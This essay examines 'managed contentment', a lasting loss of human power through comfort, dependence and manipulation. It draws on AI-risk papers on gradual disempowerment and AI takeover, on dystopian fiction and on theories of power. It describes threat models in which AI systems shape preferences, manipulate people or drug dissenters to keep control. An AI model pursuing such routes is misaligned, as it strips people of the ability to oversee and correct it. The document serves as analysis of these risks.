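# Managed contentment and the permanent loss of human power

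## What managed contentment is and why it might last

Managed contentment is lasting rule in which those in power keep it by leaving people satisfied, misinformed or dependent, and seldom need force. The rulers may be a government, a small group or a collection of AI systems. In some versions nobody rules in the ordinary sense, and institutions keep running without direction from the people who live under them. The idea has a long history in fiction and political theory, and it has become a topic in research on AI risk because machines able to do most human work would let a state or company look after a population without needing anything back from it.

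Imagine a country some decades from now. Automated farms, warehouses and clinics supply everyone with food and good medical care, and a monthly payment covers the rest. Crime is rare. Most people spend much of the day in games and virtual worlds that adapt to their tastes, and most have an AI companion that serves as a friend, adviser or therapist, and for many as a partner. Elections take place every few years. The winners ask AI systems which laws to pass, the systems draft the laws, and no legislator can follow the text without asking another AI system to explain it. If a majority comes to want fewer data centres and more farmland, they can say so and vote for it, but the data centres are built anyway, because the budgets and contracts that determine what gets built run without their involvement. No human in the country, including its ministers, can change a large decision, and hardly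 anyone minds.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes much of this, sector by sector, in arguing that humanity could lose power gradually, without a coup.

### Losing power, and losing it for good

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". By this definition, the people in the imagined country are disempowered, even though they can order whatever they like for dinner. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) help explain why in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that someone can have it at one level and lack it at another. A person may control her evening but not the energy grid. Because control includes choosing goals, people can also lose it when they stop choosing goals, give up after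 a first failure, or swap productive goals for unproductive ones, even if no machine gains control.

Permanence is harder to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic means of restoring it remains. Dependence on machines does not meet that test by itself, and neither does a spell of lost control that ends. They keep two quantities apart. One, H, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much influence people have at a given time. The other, Q, is the probability that people keep or regain their influence, given some hazardous process F:

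Q = 1 − P(permanent loss | F)

A country under foreign occupation may have an H close to 0 and a fairly high Q. Nobody has measured either number. The notation is mainly useful for keeping the two distinct in an argument, because evidence that people have little say today doesn't show whether they could get it back.

The philosopher Toby Ord sets a less demanding standard. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a world in which civilisation survives but stays fixed in a terrible form, with little or no value. In a passage reproduced in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he adds that such a state need not be impossible to break out of, nor last millions of years. But entering it must shut off almost all of humanity's good prospects, so that when it ends, collapse or extinction is more likely than recovery. A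 bad regime that leaves those prospects intact when it ends counts only as a dark age.

Neither test settles whether a lawful procedure that nobody wants to use is a realistic means of restoring power. Suppose the imagined country keeps its parliament, its courts and a lawful procedure for switching the systems off, but for two hundred years nobody has wanted to use it. If everything else still worked, the loss of power would last only as long as people lacked the will to reverse it. The claim that managed contentment is permanent is therefore largely a claim that satisfaction, ignorance and dependence can renew themselves in each generation, and it needs evidence that they can.

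### Where it falls among Ord's dystopias

Ord sorts unrecoverable dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes the three categories as dystopias wanted by none, some or most of those people.

An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but that persists because choices that are sensible for each person produce a bad collective result. The entry's toy example, from the blogger Scott Alexander, is a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but none can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or, on a local scale, arguably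 in North Korea. A desired dystopia contains little of value even though most of its inhabitants want it.

Managed contentment belongs mainly among the desired dystopias, but the fit is loose. The EA Forum's example of a desired dystopia, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a civilisation of digital minds that appears to thrive but has no conscious experience. This example is of little use in thinking about contented human beings, who are conscious and may enjoy themselves a great deal. Ord's category also includes a judgement about value, whereas managed contentment describes how rulers keep power. That judgement depends on the moral theory. According to the Forum's entry, classical utilitarianism might count even a world where everyone lived like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries as a dystopia if it lasted forever, because so much more happiness was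 attainable. Whether a comfortable life without power is good is a separate question from whether it would last.

Outsiders can also mistake quiet for contentment. Quiescence, the absence of open challenge from people who have grounds for one, can result from fear or resignation as well as satisfaction. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one held privately. A society where this is widespread would look like a desired dystopia from outside but would really be an enforced or undesired one.

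### Three ways AI could disempower people

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what exactly people would lose if AI systems seized power, and separates three things.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone. One party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Such power can be harmless. For example, a basketball coach who sets the training with the team's consent, and for its good, doesn't disempower the players. But illegitimate power may amount to domination even if the holder never uses it. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaning. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

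The citizens of the imagined country are clearly disenfranchised. They are plausibly dominated too, since the systems that run the country could coerce them, though they have no need to. Whether the citizens are incapacitated is less clear. They have food, company and medicine, but only because these are provided to them, and a person who receives dinner every night may have no power to obtain it.

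Bales considers a similar case on a larger scale, in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and decide nearly everything that happens in it. He calls this disenfranchisement but leaves somewhat open whether it is also disempowerment, because he finds it hard to decide whether that word applies without first deciding how bad the outcome would be. He also mentions, following the political theorist Steven Lukes, that AI systems might shape human preferences and beliefs and so steer civilisation through people's own choices. This isn't strictly disenfranchisement, since humans still make the decisions, but it may well be the central case of managed contentment.

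Bales's argument assumes that AI systems will acquire great power and lack concern for human flourishing, and he finds that the most radical outcomes also require systems with goals that span long periods and vast resources. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. If his assumptions are applied to contented populations, it is also unclear why systems indifferent to human welfare would keep anyone comfortable. Bales partly answers this by noting that force invites retaliation, so trade, or economic pressure and social manipulation, may be safer ways to get human labour or prevent human resistance. Keeping people comfortable might then be easier than using force. That reason weakens as the systems grow strong enough to ignore people altogether.

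### Why it mattered that societies needed people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without any takeover. They note that economies, cultures and states give people, on the whole, much of what they want, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People have kept these systems serving them partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly without meaning to, because the systems run on human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. A firm needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A creed needs living followers, so one that ruins them tends to disappear with them.

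Then AI systems learn to do the work better and more cheaply. Firms that keep people in charge lose ground to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. As the need for people shrinks, their deliberate means of influence weaken too, since a strike by workers the employer doesn't need does the employer no harm. Where an economy or a culture already rewards something harmful, such as addictive media, AI systems can exploit that reward more efficiently than people did. The damage also spreads between sectors, because companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Even the remedies can move the weakness elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it no longer depends on citizens for revenue, and they lose the bargaining position they had as taxpayers. Eventually, people can no longer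 command resources or influence outcomes.

There is some historical support for the idea that states serve their citizens better when they need them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that reliance on citizens for taxes and military service pushed states towards more responsive institutions. They add the example of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be more independent of their citizens. But these are differences of degree, since every state so far has needed human officials and soldiers who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has ever seen this dependence vanish, so the last steps of the argument are extrapolation.

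Prosperity can hide the loss of human power. Output grows quickly, and people may live well on dividends or public payments while labour's share of income falls towards zero. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse later, before automation is complete. The usual warning sign, falling living standards, would come late or not at all.

The paper calls this milder condition relative disempowerment, in which people keep substantial wealth in absolute terms but lose their share of influence. It compares their position to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways have better means of expression than ever but are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks rich. AI operations might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop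 making goods that only humans buy. The paper compares people in this state to cattle on an industrial farm, housed and fed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

Managed contentment fits the relative condition. It might outlast the first stages of the absolute condition, because absorbing virtual worlds and pleasant drugs could stay cheap after necessities became expensive. But even in the relative condition, comfort lasts only as long as something keeps supplying it, and the recipients cannot force the supply to continue.

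*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, raises three objections. The first is that handing decisions to AI may be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning that its aims match what people want, since human rulers are often selfish and incompetent. This objection has force as long as people can take the decisions back, but once they can't, everything depends on the systems staying good. The second is that society might deal with the problems as they emerge. That works best for problems that hurt, such as lower wages and failing hospitals, because people notice them. Under managed contentment the loss of power produces few complaints, so society has less to respond to. The third is that outcomes of this kind are perhaps ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though that figure is one person's guess.

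### With a designer and without one

A ruler may deliberately keep people content because satisfied people cause less trouble than frightened ones. The ruler could be a dictator with a generous welfare budget, or a small group that uses AI systems to take power from everyone else. Bales mentions the second case but sets it aside.

The undesigned version has no such planner. Firms automate to stay competitive, governments to save money and keep up with rivals, and lonely people turn to AI companions because the companions are patient and always available. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how each transfer of a decision to a machine may be reasonable, while the transfers together weaken the institutions through which people could revise them. This resembles how an undesired dystopia comes about, except that the inhabitants may end up liking the result.

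How long managed contentment could last depends partly on whether anyone designed it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues, in 80,000 Hours' summary, that past totalitarian regimes ended either in military defeat or at a succession, when new leaders loosened the system, partly because they had heard how much better people lived elsewhere. He puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5%, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is much lower. Both estimates are judgements, and neither is specifically about rule by contentment. A designed order of contentment shares those weak points, at least while its designers are mortal and have rivals. An undesigned order has no dictator whose death could weaken it, but it also has nobody whose job is to keep people happy, so a change in what is profitable could end the contentment without giving anyone their power back.

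### What a recovery would need

Recovery means that the ruled regain real influence over their collective future. Chin and colleagues' definition of control suggests what this requires, though they do not list the requirements themselves. People will make recovery a goal only if they want it and believe that another arrangement could work. To achieve it, they must also be able to act, have an opportunity to succeed, and be able to run things afterwards.

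The methods that give managed contentment its name mostly work by reducing people's desire for change. Prosperity and public services remove grounds for complaint. Upbringing, propaganda and AI systems that gradually alter their users' tastes could change what people want, and drugs, brain stimulation or genetic selection might do so more directly.

Censorship undermines belief in an alternative, and so does entertainment that crowds out news. On Caplan's account, a world without freer countries would too, since people would have nothing to compare their own country with. Belief can also fail without a censor. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models N agents, made up of people and AI systems that learn from each other's opinions, where λ₁ and λ₂ measure how far each side trusts the other. The tipping point is where (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ equals 1. When this product was 0.9, the simulated groups moved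 towards the truth. When it was 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false belief. The agents are idealised, and the model doesn't establish how far real people defer to AI in this way, but it shows that mutual deference alone can be enough to lock a group into a false belief.

Deskilling, dependence and the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe all reduce people's ability to regain power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, counts deskilling as disempowerment only when people need the skill to see the world accurately, recognise what they value or act on it. By that test, a town would lose little if its residents forgot how to bake bread, but it would be less able to govern itself if none of them could read a budget.

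Satisfaction does much less to close off openings than surveillance that detects unrest early, security forces with no human members who might refuse orders, and the absence of outside rivals. That is a reason to doubt that any regime would rely on contentment alone. It also makes the four conditions hard to judge one at a time. A ruler who could completely block any one of them could ignore the other three, but a partial block may fail when another condition improves. For example, a visible crisis may convince people that an arrangement they took for granted can be changed.

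## Comfortable servitude in novels and social criticism

Novelists and essayists described most of the mechanisms of managed contentment long before social scientists tried to measure them. A novel can't show that a mechanism would work on real people, because its author decides the outcome. But the author does have to work out what keeps people content, who benefits, and what happens to anyone who still objects.

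### Habit and loss of practice

Étienne de la Boétie, a French judge, wrote his *Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* in 1552 or 1553, according to Rothbard's *The Political Thought of Étienne de la Boétie*. He wanted to know why a million people obey a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. He thought cowardice couldn't explain this, because so many people have little to fear from one man. His main answer is habit. The generation that loses its freedom submits because it has to, but its children obey without regret because nobody longs for what they have never had. He thought pleasure also keeps people obedient. After the city of Sardis rebelled, the Persian king Cyrus opened brothels, taverns and public games there instead of stationing an army, and La Boétie reports that Cyrus never had to use force against its people again.

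The tyrant gains from this, and so does a network of people below him, who defend his rule because they profit from it. La Boétie thought that a few people, mostly educated ones, never get used to subjection. They achieve little because they can't speak or act openly and so never find each other. His remedy is for everyone to stop serving. The tyrant would then fall like a statue without its pedestal, because he spies with his subjects' eyes and strikes with their arms. This remedy works only against a ruler who needs his subjects, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end that need.

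The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a gentler version that needs no tyrant. In *Democracy in America*, he describes citizens who are equal, isolated from everyone but family and friends, and busy with small pleasures. Above them stands a "tutelary" power, which acts as their guardian. It resembles a parent, but it keeps people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It provides security, supplies their needs and manages their main concerns, and because they exercise their own judgement less each year, they gradually lose it. Tocqueville identifies no class that profits. Citizens may even elect the government and console themselves that they chose their own guardians. The government doesn't imprison people who object, but its net of small, uniform rules stops even energetic and original people from rising above the crowd.

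Tocqueville offers uncertain support for the idea that comfortable servitude would be permanent. He doubted that people who had given up running their own minor affairs could choose good leaders, and he called an elected government over such people a "short-lived monster". He expected the nation either to create freer institutions or to submit to a single master. He also thought that local assemblies, voluntary associations, courts and a free press could protect people's independence. In a later work he argued that revolts often come when conditions are improving, which fits poorly with the idea that comfort pacifies people.

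### Satisfaction without an obvious ruler

The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought the rich societies of his day had already reached something like this condition. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) argued that they keep people compliant by "delivering the goods". Rising living standards make protest look useless, especially when it loses the protester money or position. The economy also shapes people's needs, so they come to want what it can sell them. He thought it made little difference whether the system that met these needs was authoritarian. Business gains most, but workers gain enough to want to preserve the system too, so the two classes that Marx expected to fight end up on the same side. Marcuse looked for objectors among outsiders, such as the unemployed and persecuted minorities. He feared that society would reduce most other opposition to a choice among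 policies that left the system intact.

The problem with Marcuse's argument is how he separates people's real interests from the ones they feel. He says that people must see the difference for themselves, but that they can do so only if they feel a need to change their lives, and that society represses this need. A contented population therefore confirms the theory, and it is hard to see what such a population could do to count against it. Marcuse admitted that he wavered between the hypothesis that industrial society could prevent fundamental change for the foreseeable future and the hypothesis that forces within it could break it open. He thought the first tendency dominant, and he doubted that even a catastrophe would bring change unless people understood what society was preventing. Within a few years, student protesters in several rich countries had taken up his book, so society had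 not fully absorbed its opposition.

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the American critic Neil Postman argued that television was turning news, politics, religion and education into entertainment, and that audiences were losing the habit of following an argument. No ruler imposes this change. Broadcasters and advertisers gain from it, but none of them set out to make citizens passive. Anyone who objects can publish freely but has few readers. In his foreword, which the study guide *George Orwell* quotes at length, Postman says that Orwell feared people who would ban books, whereas Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one.

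### Rulers who claim to serve happiness

Postman's contrast makes Huxley's world sound gentler than it is. In *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows embryos in bottles and divides them into castes, from the clever Alphas to the Epsilons, whose growth it deliberately stunts. Recorded voices repeat slogans to sleeping children until each caste likes its own work and feels lucky not to belong to another. Adults have plenty of sex and entertainment but no families, and a drug called soma removes any remaining unhappiness. But Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, also keeps the Bible and Shakespeare locked away and blocks a scientific paper that might lead the higher castes to think life has a purpose beyond happiness. The rulers replaced violence with conditioning after a long war and massacres of people who rejected their system.

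The novel has three main objectors. Bernard Marx is an Alpha who resents being too short for his caste, and Helmholtz Watson is too talented for the slogans he writes. John, known as the Savage, grew up on a reservation with a volume of Shakespeare. When John throws away hospital workers' soma and starts a riot, the police calm the crowd with soma vapour and a recorded speech. Mond sends Bernard and Helmholtz to islands to live among other misfits but refuses to let John go with them. John retreats to a lighthouse, sightseers pursue him, and he hangs himself.

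Francis Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, calls *Brave New World* a subtler dystopia than *Nineteen Eighty-Four* because nobody gets hurt and everyone gets what they want. That describes ordinary citizens well enough, but it leaves out the islands where the regime sends dissatisfied Alphas. The regime needs intelligent Alphas, so it will keep producing some who are dissatisfied. Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, claims that a society without lower castes would be worse. When the Controllers settled Cyprus entirely with Alphas, he says, nobody wanted the dull jobs and the colony collapsed into civil war. Machines able to do those jobs would remove that reason for breeding an underclass.

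Fyodor Dostoevsky had already given a ruler the same defence in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan Karamazov tells his brother a story in which Christ returns to Seville during the Inquisition and is arrested by the Grand Inquisitor, an old cardinal. The cardinal argues that most people can't bear freedom and are happier when someone takes it from them. Bread alone won't keep them obedient, because they also need someone to settle their consciences, so the Church gives them miracle, mystery and authority, and permission to sin. He says the ruled are as happy as children, while the few who rule are miserable because they know the truth. He plans to burn Christ, but when Christ answers only with a kiss, the cardinal releases him and tells him never to come back.

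The Inquisitor and Mond both depend on a low opinion of human nature, but in Huxley's novel the state changes that nature. This matters for whether such rule could last. A follower of Tocqueville might say that restlessness comes from needs that rulers can distort but can't destroy. *The Brave New World?*, in First Things, contrasts this view with Huxley's assumption that engineering can remove those needs from everyone except the few bred to rule. If Huxley is right only about engineered people, we can learn little from his novel about whether ordinary people would stay content.

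Huxley returned to the subject in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), a book of essays, and wrote that his prophecies were coming true much sooner than he had expected. He blamed overpopulation and the growth of large organisations, and described the available methods of control, including propaganda, sleep-teaching and drugs. He admitted that standardising people genetically was still impossible. He thought defenders of liberty had overlooked people's "almost infinite appetite for distractions". He wanted schools to teach children how propaganda works.

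### Machines as guardians

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, where the Machine brings them food, music and medical care at the press of a button. They exchange second-hand ideas by screen and dislike meeting in person. Nobody obviously benefits from this arrangement, and the Central Committee mostly announces changes that were happening anyway. Kuno, a young man whose complaints embarrass his mother, finds his own way to the surface. The Machine's repair equipment drags him back, and the authorities threaten him with Homelessness, which means exposure to air that people believe will kill them.

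The Machine then begins to fail. The music jars, the bath water smells, and people complain at first, then get used to it. Each technician understands one part, and no one understands the whole. When the repair equipment breaks, nobody can mend it, and the underground civilisation dies. Kuno dies too, but he has seen people living on the surface and believes they will carry on. In Forster's account, the people inside the system lose their contentment without regaining power, because they no longer know how to use it.

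In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), the machines that look after people do not break down. Humanoid robots arrive with instructions to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They do all the work, then forbid driving, most tools and any hobby that might injure someone. People who remain unhappy are given a drug or brain surgery. The robots gain nothing from this and believe they are helping. Their inventor, Sledge, tries and fails to destroy the installation that controls them. The robots operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that a tumour had caused his delusions about them. Underhill, the main character, sees what has happened and hurriedly assures the robots that he is happy. He looks as satisfied as Sledge, but he is only pretending, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

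Iain M. Banks drew the favourable picture in his Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). The Culture is a spacefaring civilisation in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds manage almost everything. Its human citizens need no money, live for centuries in good health, and can release drugs from their own glands. They spend their time on games, art, travel and love affairs. They vote on some large questions and can leave, and a whole faction breaks away when the Culture goes to war. Horza, the main character of the first novel, is an outsider who fights the Culture because he thinks it has handed life over to machines, but he dies and the Culture wins the war.

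Unlike Williamson's humans, who have nowhere to go, Banks's have the right to leave, but this gives them no power over the Minds. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's machines manoeuvre a bored champion into a political mission, and he never learns the full extent of their manipulation. If the Minds stopped being kind, their citizens would have no obvious way to restrain them. Banks makes the arrangement attractive by making the Minds good, but anyone defending it would need to explain why they would be.

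### Why Huxley and Orwell disagreed about stability

In October 1949, Huxley, who had taught Orwell French at Eton, wrote to him about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Open Culture's *Aldous Huxley to George Orwell* (2025) reprints the letter in full. Huxley praised the novel but doubted that a policy of "the boot-on-the-face" could go on indefinitely. He thought rulers would find less wasteful methods, and could satisfy their lust for power just as completely by making people love their servitude as by beating them. He expected them to discover within a generation that conditioning infants and hypnotising people with the help of drugs worked better than prisons. No government is known to have adopted that programme, but his more general argument, that ruling by force is more wasteful than keeping people content, doesn't depend on hypnosis.

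In *Freedom and Happiness*, his 1946 review of Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, Orwell had already complained that Huxley's rulers have no hunger for power and no strong reason to stay at the top, and that life under them is so pointless that such a society could hardly endure. This isn't entirely fair to Mond, whose reason for ruling is his belief that he is protecting everyone's happiness. But that belief could fade, and Huxley doesn't explain what would replace it. O'Brien, the torturer in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, answers Orwell's complaint by declaring that the Party wants power as an end in itself. Huxley's argument that rulers would use less cruelty because it is inefficient has little force against rulers who enjoy it.

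Huxley and Orwell disagree more sharply about whether comfort protects rulers. Huxley thinks it does, but in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a forbidden book that the hero reads argues that comfort would bring them down. If machines gave everyone leisure and security, the masses would learn to read and think, notice that the privileged minority served no purpose, and sweep it away. The Party therefore keeps industry running but wastes the surplus on permanent war, so that goods never reach the people who might become "too comfortable, and hence, in the long run, too intelligent".

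Before the war, Orwell's view was closer to Huxley's. According to the chapter *George Orwell's Dystopian Socialism*, he feared that a mechanised world in which nothing went wrong would make people soft and helpless. The two views are compatible if the effect of leisure depends on education. People with leisure might become the restless public of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* if they also had schooling and news from abroad, and Huxley's contented one if they did not.

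The two novels are more alike in their use of entertainment than Postman suggests. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the proles, perhaps 85% of Oceania's people, are poor but distracted by films, football, beer and gambling, and the police remove the few who seem likely to cause trouble. According to the novel's forbidden book, masses with no standards of comparison never realise that they are oppressed, a harsher version of La Boétie's point about habit.

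Orwell also lists four ways a ruling group can fall: an enemy conquers it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it allows a discontented middle group to form, or it loses its confidence and will to govern. He thinks the last matters most. Oceania guards against conquest by having two evenly matched rivals, and against discontent by training its officials to believe whatever the Party needs. Huxley's World State has no foreign rivals, and it conditions its middle group and exiles the exceptions.

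### What can be tested

Orwell and Huxley disagree about whether comfort pacifies people, which can be tested. If it does, governments that supply prosperity and services should face less opposition, and opposition should return when these decline, unless people have lost the wish or the ability to object. Orwell predicts that prosperity will eventually produce more opposition, at least where people can also read and compare their lives with others'.

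Postman, Huxley and Orwell all hold that entertainment displaces politics. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who gain access to entertainment follow public affairs less, and whether they would look for forbidden news if it were easy to get. Postman's version is the hardest to test, because it concerns how a whole culture argues, and no country without television would provide a clean comparison.

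Tocqueville and Forster expect skills to vanish when people stop using them. Forster's characters notice the failures around them but don't know what to do. Huxley and Williamson claim that drugs can remove the wish to object. Huxley's drug must also leave people fit for work the next morning, but Williamson's robots don't need anyone to work, so almost any sedative would do.

Fiction about lasting comfort also assumes, usually without argument, a ruler who never errs or tires. Huxley's ten Controllers never quarrel over who should succeed them, and Williamson's robots never break down. Banks's Minds can make mistakes, but they don't stop caring about their citizens. Forster rejects the assumption, and Tocqueville expected the vices of rulers to ruin his elected guardians quickly. In Zamyatin's *We*, an engineer believes that history has had its last revolution, and a rebel tells him that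 there can't be a last one, just as there is no largest number. A machine might escape the succession problem that Caplan describes, but it could still make a mistake that nobody was left to correct.

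## How shaping what people want differs from ruling by force

The Controllers in Huxley's *Brave New World* use police, free drugs and sleep-teaching on the same population, and readers don't need to know which of these keeps the peace. In a real society, the difference matters because a regime that relies on its police will fail in different circumstances from one whose subjects have learned to like it.

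### Four ways to get compliance

Suppose a town's main employer, a mine, turns the river brown, and the owners want the townspeople to put up with it. They could use force or the threat of it, by sacking anyone who complains and calling in the police against protesters. They could bribe every household with a yearly payment. They could try persuasion, by publishing honest water tests and arguing that the jobs are worth the dirt. Or they could use manipulation, by hiding the tests and paying for school lessons that present brown as the normal colour of rivers. Manipulation is influence on beliefs or desires that bypasses or subverts a person's own reasoning.

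| | If the ruler stopped | What the ruler must keep paying for | Does the subject know? | What an outsider could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Most people would stop complying once they felt safe | Guards, informers and punishments, though a credible threat is cheaper | Yes | Arrests and police, but very little if fear alone is enough |
| Bribery | Compliance would last about as long as the money | The payments, and larger ones if people come to expect more | Usually | Budgets, and complaints when payments fall |
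| Persuasion | People would carry on while the reasons still convinced them | Little, apart from answers to new objections | Yes | The arguments, which people can repeat and defend |
| Manipulation | People would carry on until the effect faded or they found out | Control of information and of each generation's upbringing | No, or only in part | Concealed facts, and different opinions among people who escaped the influence |

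Persuasion and manipulation both leave people doing what the ruler wants without further pressure. A ruler who wants lasting obedience but has a bad case can't rely on persuasion, so manipulation is the attractive choice. But a ruler who wants to control what children learn may still need some force and money. The sociologist Barrington Moore, quoted in Lukes's *Power* (2005), objected to the idea that cultures persist through inertia. He argued that people have to recreate a set of values in every generation, and that the methods have included beatings, prison, bribes and schooling.

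The last column of the table shows the main difficulty for the theory. Anyone can claim that a contented population has been manipulated, and the people will deny it whether or not it is true.

### Lukes's three dimensions of power

Lukes first set out his account in 1974, in response to a dispute about who ran American cities. The political scientist Robert Dahl had studied New Haven in the 1950s by recording whose proposals succeeded in important decisions on urban renewal, schools and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl found no ruling elite. His idea of power was much like the one Bales uses, getting others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Researchers can observe this kind of power when two sides openly disagree. In the mining town, the owners would show this first dimension of power if they won a council vote on cleaning up the river.

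Two critics, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, pointed out that the owners might prevent the vote. This is agenda control, which means exercising power by deciding which options others get to consider. A mayor might refuse to hear complaints about the river, or send them to a committee that never meets. The townspeople would still be angry, and a researcher who talked to them would find out. But if the researcher found no grievance, open or hidden, Bachrach and Baratz thought the right conclusion was that people agreed with how things stood.

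Lukes rejected that conclusion. His third dimension is the power to prevent grievances from forming, by shaping what people perceive, believe and prefer. They then accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, think it natural, or believe God ordained it. He called this the "supreme" exercise of power. Institutions and habits can produce the same effect without anyone choosing it. *Three‐Dimensional Power* (Dowding, 2006) accepts that people can acquiesce in their own domination, and Dowding thinks it makes a moral difference whether those who dominate them realise they are doing so. The mine owners might not realise it, if they sincerely believe that rivers are brown.

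Nelson Polsby, who took Dahl's side, objected that if an analyst may decide what a group's real interests are, he can call its members deluded whenever they disagree with him, and no evidence could prove him wrong. Marcuse's argument about contented workers has the same weakness. Lukes answered that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. In the mining town, somebody could publish the water tests. If people read them, had no reason to fear the owners, and still didn't mind the river, the charge of manipulation would look weak. But the more control the owners have over information, the harder it is for anyone to publish the tests.

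By 2005 Lukes thought his original definition of power was partly wrong. He had defined power over people as affecting them in a way contrary to their interests, but a person can hold power without using it, and can use it to help. He also admitted that he had treated each party as having a single set of interests. Both corrections apply to a government that keeps its people healthy and entertained, because it serves several of their interests while damaging their interest in running their own affairs.

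### A quiet valley in Appalachia

In *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982; first published in 1980), the political sociologist John Gaventa tried to apply Lukes's idea to the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area in parts of Kentucky and Tennessee. Outside companies controlled the land and minerals, which then had British owners, and local people were poor. Gaventa asked why the residents stayed quiet under such glaring inequality, when one might expect upheaval.

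His evidence combined this mismatch with the valley's history. He argued that corporate control of land and minerals had, over time, brought some issues and voices into local politics and kept others out, and that at its most extreme this led people to accept and even defend an unjust arrangement. This approach improves on merely observing that nobody is protesting, because it explains how the quiet came about. But a company that controls the land and the jobs can also punish people, so the same history would explain the quiet equally well if people were frightened rather than convinced.

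In a later conference paper, *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) conceded part of this, accepting that someone who sets out to explain quiescence may underestimate the resistance that does occur. Over the previous forty years, two large community organisations had grown up in the area and fought destructive mining and unequal taxation. Both began with activists' research documenting how unequally the land was owned. This suggests that at least some residents had lacked facts, or a way of acting together, more than the wish to object. In 2016 about 80% of voters in the valley's four counties chose Donald Trump, and Gaventa thought that such results hid the local campaigns against mining companies. The campaigns had not ended the valley's poverty, which he described as persistent and apparently deepening.

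### The fox and the widows

Lukes's third dimension has a possible rival explanation, because people can also stop wanting things without any influence from the powerful. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes concludes that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what is available. Wanting something impossible is uncomfortable, so the mind drops the want. The fox doesn't choose to do this, and would deny that it had happened.

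In Elster's narrow case, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains it, a person has a desire or aspiration and then rejects it on finding that it can't be met. Someone raised under managed contentment may never have had the desire. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have written about people more like this, whose expectations were low from the start.

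Sen's best-known example, which Lukes reports, comes from a 1944 survey, taken the year after the great Bengal famine. Widows were considerably worse off than widowers in health and nutrition. Yet 48.5% of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. When asked about indifferent health alone, 45.6% of the widowers said yes and none of the widows did. Sen concluded that people who have quietly accepted deprivation report less dissatisfaction than their condition warrants. Nussbaum describes an Indian woman who carried heavy loads at a brick kiln where women could not win promotion or learn the skills taught to men, and who considered this normal.

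The survey doesn't show how the widows felt in private. Some may have thought it improper to complain to a stranger, in which case the figures would partly reflect caution. The example is strong because health can be checked independently. A doctor can find that a woman who calls herself well is malnourished, but no comparable examination can show whether someone who says she has no interest in politics would be better off with a vote.

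This makes it hard to tell an adaptive preference from an ordinary change of mind. People often drop ambitions for good reasons, as when a man of fifty stops wanting to be a professional footballer. Elster separates the two by how the change came about. Someone who tries city life and finds that they like it has learned something, and a Stoic who trains himself to want less controls the change, but the fox does neither. *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) offers a different test, which is whether the person ends up with coherent preferences, as they do after deliberate planning but not after sour grapes. The fox presumably still likes sweet fruit, and wouldn't call an identical bunch on a lower branch sour.

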